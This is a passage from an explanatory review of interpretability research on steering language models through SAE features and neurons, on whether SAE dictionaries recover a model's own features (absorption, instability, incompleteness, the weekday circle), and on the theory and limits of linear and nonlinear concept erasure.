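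A feature in Gemma 2 2B, whose label also mentioned AI disclaimers, gave a cleaner result. Steering it to −200 made the model talk about "we" in all 36 answers, compared with 5.6% of answers without steering. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and almost nine in ten answers still passed the wording check. This shows that one direction can have different readable effects at different strengths, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A search through the top 50 features in Qwen found no other clear case.

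The researchers then subtracted three Qwen features together: one for philosophy of mind, the disclaimer feature, and one for wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at strength 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they subtracted all three, some recipes kept their layout but were filled with meaningless codes, such as "Vc. 100+" after the word "Tomato".

The three pushes are nearly perpendicular, so they add up to a larger push of about 955 units, and its size alone might have caused the damage. To check this, the researchers applied other pushes of about the same size and counted the placeholder codes in answers to six prompts.

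| Push | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |
| Fifty random directions | 6 of 2,400 |

The kind of damage therefore depended on the directions as well as the size of the push, though the evidence is only seven answers, six of them to the prompts about soup and changing a tyre. The other pushes also did damage, and random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

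The usual automatic checks, which flag very short answers, repeated words and repeated characters, missed much of this damage. They flagged no failures at some settings where vocabulary variety had dropped to about a third of normal. Earlier steering studies that relied on such checks may have counted badly degraded text as a success.

### Pushing one neuron at a time

Steering a single neuron works the same way as steering a feature, with the neuron's output weights as the direction. It is much quicker to set up than steering with an SAE, because the neurons are already part of the model, and a researcher can test every one of them.

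In one online experiment, the experimenters pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Some neurons may have produced a new identity in both directions, so the share that did so at least once is between 3.9% and 7.7%.

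These counts come from one question and depend on the size of the push and the rules for sorting replies. They don't show that thousands of neurons each store a character, since a push could also work by weakening the model's usual one. In separate work on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, Anthropic found that steering away from a direction associated with the Assistant character made the models invent other identities. With enough steering, they sometimes wrote in a theatrical, mystical style whatever the prompt, somewhat like the contemplative answers from the smaller Qwen model.

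If single neurons can do the same, the identity that appears may have little to do with the texts that activate the neuron. Someone could test this by rephrasing the question to see whether the same identity returns, and by checking how often random pushes of the same size produce identities.

Methods for changing a model's personality usually edit many neurons at once. Zheng, Yang and colleagues report in *DPN-LE* that most of these methods significantly reduce the model's general performance, and they question whether all the edited neurons are directly related to personality. If some mainly serve other functions, editing fewer neurons could preserve more of the model's abilities.

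## Are the features found the units that the model itself uses?

A dictionary feature can have an accurate label and a strong effect on the output without being one of the parts that the model computes with. Many researchers have hoped that dictionary features are such parts. The strong form of the claim is that a language model computes with a fixed list of features, which a good enough dictionary recovers. Some of the interest in dictionaries for AI safety depends on this claim, because someone with the whole list could check it for anything that would make the model lie.

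Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones). An SAE could fail to find such a set even if the model has one, so most of the evidence is more directly about the dictionaries SAEs learn than about the model.

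### Features that divide and combine

Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco feature in the smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, two narrower features in its place in the middle dictionary, and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in which one feature fires on tokens starting with a capital L and another on tokens starting with a lowercase l. Together, the two can serve as a general "starts with L" feature.

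A larger dictionary can also contain combinations that the model never represents as single features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network uses six features to represent three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might find those six, while a larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favours the nine combinations over the six features that the network uses because the combinations incur a smaller L1 penalty. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2, while a single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41.

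To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions of its own and rebuilt each of the first SAE's directions from about four of them on average. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the rugby direction included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

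GPT-4o-mini then read descriptions of a feature's parts and tried to pick the matching feature out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. We would expect this if the large dictionary had combined concepts that are separate in a small one.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may be only partly a combination of these parts. The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from them or just represents him along a direction close to those of related concepts.

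### Why a feature stays silent on "short"

One part of the Einstein feature represented the fact that his name starts with E. Chanin and colleagues found that when a specific feature includes a general property like this, the feature for the general property may stop firing, which they call feature absorption.

They studied first letters because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked it for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at that word and looked for the dictionary feature whose encoder weights were closest to the probe's.

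In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S word except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired there instead. Gemma can give the first letter of "short", and the probe correctly detected an S in that word.

Feature 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activation. The researchers set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the score for S fell relative to the other letters. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the part of its direction that lay along the S probe, setting the feature to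 zero no longer had a significant effect. The dictionary had therefore stored the first letter of "short" in feature 1085, the feature for the word itself.

Chanin and colleagues explain this with a toy model whose features they chose. A general feature is active on 25% of inputs. A specific feature is active on 5%, and only when the general one is active too, just as every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. The two features have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and each feature has strength 1 when active. The table compares the L1 penalties of a dictionary that keeps the two features separate and one that absorbs the general feature into the specific one.

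| | Separate features | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| General feature only (20% of inputs) | 1 | 1 |
| Both features (5% of inputs) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41, with the general dictionary feature silent |
| Average over all inputs | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The dictionaries with and without absorption both rebuild every activation perfectly, but the one with absorption has a sparsity penalty about a tenth lower. The trained SAE recovered every feature correctly when the features were active independently of one another, but it learned the absorbed version when one feature's activity implied another's.

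A dictionary feature's failure to activate is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of S words and misses an arbitrary 5%. Those misses are easy to find because anyone can check a word's first letter. A deception feature could have a similar gap if some form of deception had its own feature, and the examples that activate the general feature would not reveal it.

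Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect. Their method also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position of the answer.

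The "starts with S" direction was present in Gemma's residual stream on "short", and the model used it. Absorption therefore doesn't show that Gemma lacks this feature. The dictionary assigned the direction to the wrong entry, so someone reading the list of active features would be wrong about what the model represents.

### The same data, a different dictionary

If there were one list of features and training reliably found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature with its best match in the other SAE and counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder weights and their decoder directions. This threshold is fairly generous,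 since it allows an angle of about 45°.

Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% for dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its assigned counterpart in another dictionary fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher who trains only one dictionary will therefore miss features that another run would find.

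The amount of overlap between SAEs depends on how researchers train them. Longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Larger dictionaries agreed less, which is some evidence against the strong claim. If that claim were true, we would expect larger dictionaries to come closer to the true list of features, and so to agree more.

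Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This figure can't be compared directly with the 30% and 42%, because the model and dictionary size differed and this team compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

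Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their firing less often. The automatic labels for unstable features were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

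Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Two people can likewise draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this result with artificial data, where SAEs recovered the right region but not the individual features that generated the data. In such a region, the dictionary can show roughly where the model stores something, but the individual directions depend on the random start.

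They also pooled features from many runs and used the most stable ones to start a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. This is a practical way to get a more repeatable list of features, but a repeatable list can still be wrong. The L1 penalty favours absorption whatever the starting weights, so the same mistake could easily recur in every run.

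### What a dictionary leaves out

A small dictionary may miss a concept entirely or cover it with a broader feature. To distinguish these cases, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they called stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature adds information that the small dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the small dictionary already represented much the same thing, and the stitched version now represents it twice.

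Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosines as a guide. New features usually helped if their cosine with every existing feature was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fired on "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. Stitching continued up to 12,288 features, and each larger dictionary contributed new information as well as finer versions of old features.

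Even Anthropic's largest dictionary was incomplete, as the missing London boroughs showed. To find out which concepts get a feature, Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare concepts usually didn't.

Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million working features, that is roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

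This relationship held for all three dictionaries, which describe the same layer of the same model. How far the list extends therefore depends largely on how many features the researchers trained. Claude may represent a borough missing from the list by combining other features, or it may have no direction for that borough at this layer and produce the name only when a question requires it.

Each dictionary also leaves a reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tried to predict this error from the original activation with a linear formula, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In most layers, this explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. For the whole error, including its direction, it explained between 15% and 72%. This still suggests that the SAEs mostly fail to learn large sets of directions.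 Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The part of the error that the formula could not predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, may be a different kind of problem from the predictable part. In the middle layers, when the number of active features per token was similar, larger dictionaries shrank only the predictable part and left the nonlinear error about the same size. The concepts that a larger dictionary would add are therefore probably in the predictable part. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well and had features that were harder to interpret.

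This remainder harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size, just as the predictable part did, so it is relevant to the model. A slower search for the best feature strengths reduced it only slightly, so most of it does not come from a weak encoder. This fits the formula of Gao and colleagues, in which some error remains however large the dictionary becomes. If these trends continue, adding more features will not complete the list.

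### Weekdays in a circle

The failures so far could all be faults in the SAE. The strong claim would face stronger counterevidence if some of the model's own units were not single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) defined such a unit as an irreducible feature, meaning one with several dimensions that no rotation or shift of its axes divides into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because they could vary independently. Breeds of dog might be reducible too, if each breed has its own dimension and only one is active at a time.

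The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, are about 51° apart. Monday could be at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). The two coordinates depend on each other, because knowing the first leaves only one or two possible values for the second. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, since a circle has no natural axes.

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping dictionary features with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and plotting the results. The months also formed a circle in both models, and the years of the twentieth century formed one in GPT-2. The SAE had spread each circle over many features, so a researcher reading them one at a time would not have seen the shape. Two features could span the plane of the circle, but both would have to be active for almost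 every day of the week, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

A circle also makes it easy to calculate with dates. Adding three days means turning by about 154°, so three days after Saturday is Tuesday, without a special rule for the end of the week. The researchers intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use them to do this kind of addition. They also reported that the circle represents time continuously, so that "early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday.

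Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute the last point. They moved activations around the weekday circle in equal increments at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how the output changed. It changed in seven steps, little near each day and quickly between days. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it steered activations close to the output, where few later layers remained to sharpen the differences.

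Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the model represents anything between two days. Adding a time of day to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3°, similar to the effect of unrelated phrases such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Steering halfway from one day to the next changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

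Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between the days either. Activations moved towards the centre along the line for one of the two days, not around the circle from one to the other. The researchers therefore describe the weekdays as seven spokes.

This brings the weekdays closer to the simple picture of one direction per concept, although the calendar order of the days can't be read from any single spoke. Weekdays take only seven distinct values, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. They also found that the scores of weekday tokens account for a substantial part, but not all, of the seven-step pattern. It is now less clear whether models use the circle to calculate. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and co-workers (2026), who found that a model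 can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

Some newer dictionaries have more structure than a flat list of directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe some that explicitly link general features to specific ones, which might reduce absorption, and others whose units are subspaces or curved surfaces. Researchers would still have to show that the model's representations have the structure these designs impose.

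### Reading concepts with a dictionary

If a dictionary contained the right units, it should help researchers read concepts from activations. Chanin and colleagues tested how well dictionary features identify the first letters of words, compared with linear probes. They used the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features. In every dictionary, even the best features did worse than the probes. When a dictionary had few active features per token, its best features were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in dictionaries with many active features missed fewer words but were wrong more often.

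For other concepts, the gap can be small. In *AxBench*, the dictionary feature that best detected a concept did nearly as well as a linear probe, although the feature whose label matched the concept did much worse. The dictionaries therefore contained a nearly adequate direction for many concepts, and the main difficulty was finding it.

A classifier can also combine many dictionary features, but published results conflict on how well this works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study that compared such classifiers with probes on the last token of each text and found positive results for Gemma. Last-token probes can miss information that is easier to read at an earlier token. When Kantamneni and co-workers (2025) included stronger probes that used all the tokens, the classifiers' apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the difference in probes does not explain the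 whole disagreement, because both studies looked at ways of combining tokens.

A dictionary could do worse than a probe even if it had the right units, because the concept researchers test for may not be one the model uses. OthelloGPT represents squares as "mine" and "yours", so a perfect dictionary for it would have no single feature for "black" and would do badly on a test for that concept. This does less to explain the first-letter results, where the probe found a direction that the model used and the dictionary feature that seemed to match it failed to fire in some cases where it should have.

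Defenders of SAEs also argue that detecting a known concept is the wrong test, because a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Peng and co-workers (2025) for this use. To train a probe, someone must first think of a concept and collect examples of it, and few people would have done that for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, for example.

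Discovery doesn't require the dictionary to be unique, complete or atomic. Researchers can treat each feature as a suggestion, test it, and train a probe if they need reliable detection. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. This approach works for showing that a model represents a concept, but is much less suitable for showing that it doesn't, because a concept missing from the dictionary may have been absorbed into another feature, been too rare for the dictionary to learn, or been left in the reconstruction error.

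## Can a concept be erased from activations when it is correlated with others?

Although a dictionary can't show that a concept is absent from a model's activations, a researcher with labelled examples can try to remove it. This is called concept erasure, and it means editing the activations so that the concept can no longer be read from them. A developer might use it to stop a system that screens job applications from using the applicant's gender. Mathematicians have shown that if two concepts are correlated, an edit that completely hides one must also remove part of the other.

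### What counts as erased

One classifier may detect a concept that another misses, so *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defined erasure relative to a class of classifiers. Activations "guard" a concept against a class if no classifier in it predicts the concept better than guessing the same answer for every text. Most of the theory is about linear classifiers, such as linear probes, which score a text by a weighted sum of its activations' coordinates.

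Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the exact condition for guarding a concept against linear classifiers. Write X for the activation and Z for the concept. No linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if

Cov(X, Z) = 0,

which means that no coordinate of the activation has any covariance with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the same as requiring that texts with the concept and texts without it have the same average activation. The result holds for every convex loss, which includes the losses that people normally use to train such classifiers.

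The reason is that a linear classifier's average score for a group of texts equals its score for the group's average activation, so two groups with the same average activation get the same average score. With a convex loss, variation around that average can only make the loss worse, so the classifier does best by giving every text the same score. If the average activations differ, the classifier can improve on a constant guess by putting a small weight on the direction of the difference.

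### Projecting out one direction

The simplest eraser picks a direction v of length 1 and subtracts the activation's component along it:

x' = x − (v · x)v.

A reading along v is then always zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, French had the direction F = (0.6, 0.8) and cooking had C = (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.6. Projecting out F turns C into C − 0.6F = (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8. A later layer that still reads along C would get only 0.64 of the original cooking signal. In general, if two unit vectors have cosine ρ, projecting out one leaves the other with a squared length of 1 − ρ².

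Superposition produces this kind of geometric entanglement when features share too few dimensions. It can occur even if French texts are no more likely than others to be about cooking.

An eraser can avoid the loss by using an oblique projection, which projects at a slant. The map x' = 1.25(P · x)C, where P = (0.8, −0.6) is the direction for the past, sends F to zero and leaves C unchanged. But it also sends P to 1.25C, so a passage with 2 units of the past would end up with 2.5 units of cooking. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that any linear map that erases one direction and preserves another must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This bound is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 for 0.99. No such map exists for opposite directions, which toy models of superposition often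 learn.

Researchers tested pairs of features that point in opposite directions, using small autoencoders that compressed 16 features into 4 dimensions. Projecting out feature B more than doubled the error on its partner A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only B's output weights and bias to suppress its output did not affect A. But this only hid B, since restoring the output bias, a single number, raised B's detection score from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.82.

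### From repeated projections to LEACE

Removing one classifier's direction is usually not enough to erase a concept, because a new classifier can find other directions that are partly correlated with the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore removed directions repeatedly, in a method called iterative null-space projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier, projected the data onto its null space (the directions to which its weights do not respond), and repeated both steps on the projected data until no linear classifier could do better than guessing.

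"Null It Out" applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection to GloVe word vectors to remove the difference between words associated with men and words associated with women. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still tell the two groups apart with 85.0% accuracy.

INLP also removes more than it needs to. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out only the difference between the two groups' averages. This one step hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations between other words less. The covariance condition explains why, since guarding against linear classifiers only requires making the averages equal.

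LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, meets the same condition with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For a concept recorded as a single number, its formula comes to

x' = x − Cov(X, Z) · (ẑ − mean of ẑ) / Var(ẑ),

where ẑ is the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation. The general version first rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, then removes the directions that covary with the concept, and finally undoes the rescaling.

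Belrose and colleagues give an example with four equally common activations in which the first coordinate alone carries no information about the concept. The obvious way to erase the concept is to set the second coordinate to zero.

| Activation | Concept | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Present | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | Absent | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | Present | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
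| (−1, −2) | Absent | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits make the concept unreadable, but the average squared change is 2 for the obvious eraser and 1 for LEACE. LEACE's change is smaller because it uses the first coordinate to rebuild the part of the second that is unrelated to the concept.

For the same reason, LEACE can undo some geometric entanglement. If French and cooking are the only two features and occur independently, ẑ recovers the strength of French exactly. LEACE then subtracts only the French contribution and leaves cooking at full length, as the slanted map did. It can't do this if the past is added as a third feature, because erasing French leaves only one of the two dimensions for both cooking and the past.

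In real models, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues tried both methods for erasing part of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from BERT, which has 768 dimensions per token. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, just enough to make the average activations of the 18 categories equal. INLP removed 360, and classifiers could still predict part of speech better than guessing.

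### Perpendicular directions, correlated concepts

The second kind of entanglement comes from correlations in the texts rather than from the angle between directions. Suppose a model gives every text a score a for formality and a score b for legal content, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8 because legal texts tend to be formal. The model stores the scores on perpendicular axes, so the activation is (a, b).

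Deleting the first coordinate removes the formality direction but leaves the law score unchanged. A linear classifier can still predict formality from the law score, which alone accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in formality. To prevent this, the eraser has to remove everything that covaries with formality, including most of the law score.

We can calculate the loss by splitting the law score into two parts:

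b = 0.8a + 0.6e,

where e has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with formality. After the erasure, a linear reading can no longer covary with a, so the only part of b it can track is 0.6e. This accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variance. The perpendicular axes make no difference, and neither would extra dimensions. With a correlation of 0.3, the law score would keep 91% of its variance, and with 0.95 it would keep about 10%.

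LEACE turns (a, b) into (0, b − 0.8a). For a contract with both scores at 2, the law score falls to 0.4. For a casual message about a lawsuit, with formality −1 and law 1, the law score rises to 1.8. INLP would remove both scores in this example. Its first round would remove the formality axis, and its second would remove the law axis, which still predicts formality.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLICE, an eraser designed to do less damage to a chosen second concept. It makes the covariance with the unwanted concept zero and leaves the covariance with the wanted one unchanged. In the example, it would multiply what is left of the law score by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. This restores the covariance but not the lost information, so the correlation with the true law score stays at 0.6. They prove that if two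 projections remove the same directions, linear classifiers retrained on their outputs make identical predictions, provided the training does not penalise large weights. The 36% limit therefore applies to SPLICE too.

The stretching can still help if the later layers are fixed, as in a finished language model. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of several Llama models to remove gender stereotypes about professions, such as the expectation that a plumber is a man, while keeping factual gender, such as the fact that a waitress is a woman. The table shows how many times more likely "he" became relative to "she" when a profession's stereotype or factual score rose by one unit. A value of 1 means no effect.

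| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in both models. In Llama 2 7B, however, it made the effect much stronger than in the original model, which is also a side effect. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

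### What linear erasure leaves behind

Hiding a concept from linear classifiers does not always hide it from nonlinear ones. Suppose formality and legal content are yes-or-no properties, coded as 1 and −1, again with a correlation of 0.8. The last column shows b − 0.8a, the only coordinate that LEACE leaves.

| Formal | Legal | Share of texts | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 0.2 |
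| Yes | No | 5% | −1.8 |
| No | Yes | 5% | 1.8 |
| No | No | 45% | −0.2 |

Formal and informal texts both average zero, so LEACE's guarantee holds. But the four values are all different, and a nonlinear classifier that learned them could identify every formal text. Even a threshold at zero sorts 90% of texts correctly by formality. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses, not accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, also point out that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking texts when the averages are equal.

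The same threshold identifies every legal text, so in this case the edit neither hides formality nor destroys the information about law. If the two scores instead followed a joint bell curve, zero correlation would imply independence. No classifier could then detect formality, but the lost 64% of the law score could not be recovered either.

Formality is also easy to detect among texts that share the same legal status. Among the legal texts, the formal ones are at 0.2 and the informal ones at 1.8, so even a linear classifier could separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that gender could be hidden across a collection of biographies as a whole but still be detectable among the nurses.

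He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If two yes-or-no concepts are correlated, an edit that leaves a linear signal for the second can't linearly guard the first both across all texts and within each class of the second. The same conflict arises when the goal is full independence instead of linear guarding. If the edited activations are independent of formality overall but still carry information about law, they must depend on formality within at least one class of the law concept.

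A test on BERT shows how this could affect fairness. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the embeddings of short biographies, then measured how well a classifier identified each person's profession and the gap between women and men in how often it recognised a given profession. Erasure lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The gap may have widened because of leakage within professions, since it compares women and men in the same profession.

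After a concept is erased at one layer of a deep model, later layers may still recover it. MLP layers are nonlinear, so they can take information that no linear classifier could use and make the concept easy to detect again. For example, if an edit removes a direction for "this text is in French" but the residual stream still encodes the words, later layers can compute the language from them. If the edit covers only some tokens, attention can also bring the concept back from the others.

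Belrose and colleagues therefore tried erasing a concept at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so they fitted each layer's eraser with the earlier layers already edited. When they scrubbed part of speech from LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. They took this as strong evidence that language models rely on part of speech. In Pythia 6.9B, however, the loss reached 3.57, worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only how common each token is. Some of the increase must therefore come from damage done by the edits, not just from missing information.

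### Erasing against nonlinear classifiers

One extension of linear erasure is to map activations into a much larger space of nonlinear functions and erase the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops classifiers that are linear in the new space, but not those that apply a further nonlinear function.

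Obliviator aims to make the activation and the concept fully statistically independent. It measures their dependence with HSIC, which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activation and smooth functions of the concept. With a suitable set of functions, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. No formula gives the best edit, so Obliviator trains a series of small networks, each to reduce the dependence a little while keeping the activation informative. In the reported experiments, it kept more useful information than earlier methods at every level of erasure, and more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better, lost less of it.

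Other recent methods limit the damage differently. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a learned projection to match the groups' whole distributions, not just their averages. The concept became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure again meant discarding more of the activation. Avitan and Goldberg's *MANCE* (2026) makes repeated small edits, keeping each within the region that natural activations occupy, on the theory that this spares correlated concepts. They report the best nonlinear erasure results so far, in tests on 119 settings that include 13 language models.

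Experiments like these can show only that the classifiers someone tried have failed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that two properties of an autoencoder are enough to prevent any classifier from recovering a concept. The proof assumes that those properties hold for the whole population of texts, which a finite sample can't establish. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method could block every classifier in general without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could carry the concept in encrypted form.

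### The price of perfect erasure

Even an ideal eraser has to give something up. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information it can keep. Write X' for the edited activation. If X' is independent of the concept Z and the eraser works only from X, then

I(X'; X) = I(X'; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z).

The left side is the information that the edited activation retains about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original activation that remains once the concept is known. An eraser can reach this limit if the groups' distributions are the same apart from a relabelling of the activations. The analysis assumes a finite number of possible activations, each belonging to only one group.

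The yes-or-no texts satisfy these conditions. Their activations contain 1.47 bits of information, of which perfect erasure of formality can keep at most 0.47. One edit that reaches this limit gives one value to formal legal texts and informal non-legal ones, and a second value to the other two kinds. The edited activations show only whether the two properties match. They reveal nothing about formality, but they also reveal nothing about law, because half the texts at each value are legal.

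A different edit would preserve only a little more information about whether a text is legal. If formality is perfectly erased, any classifier using the edited activations must predict "legal" equally often for formal and informal texts, since otherwise its predictions would reveal formality. But 90% of the formal texts are legal, and only 10% of the informal ones are. A classifier that predicts "legal" for half of each group is wrong for at least 40% of each, and no other proportion does better overall. Perfectly erasing formality therefore limits accuracy on law to 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

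### What "clean" can mean

A concept can in principle be removed perfectly cleanly if it is statistically independent of the other concept and the activations have enough dimensions to separate the two. If their directions overlap, the edit is then harder but still possible, unless the directions lie on the same line. When the concepts are correlated, "clean" can mean two different things, and a researcher has to choose between them.

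Erasing formality in the stricter sense leaves nothing in the activations that helps anyone guess it. As the example shows, this can also remove most of the information about law. In the weaker sense, the activations only have to reveal no more about formality than the legal content already does. An eraser can achieve this in the example by deleting the formality coordinate and keeping the law one. Anyone who reads the law coordinate can still guess formality with 90% accuracy, but only because legal texts tend to be formal.

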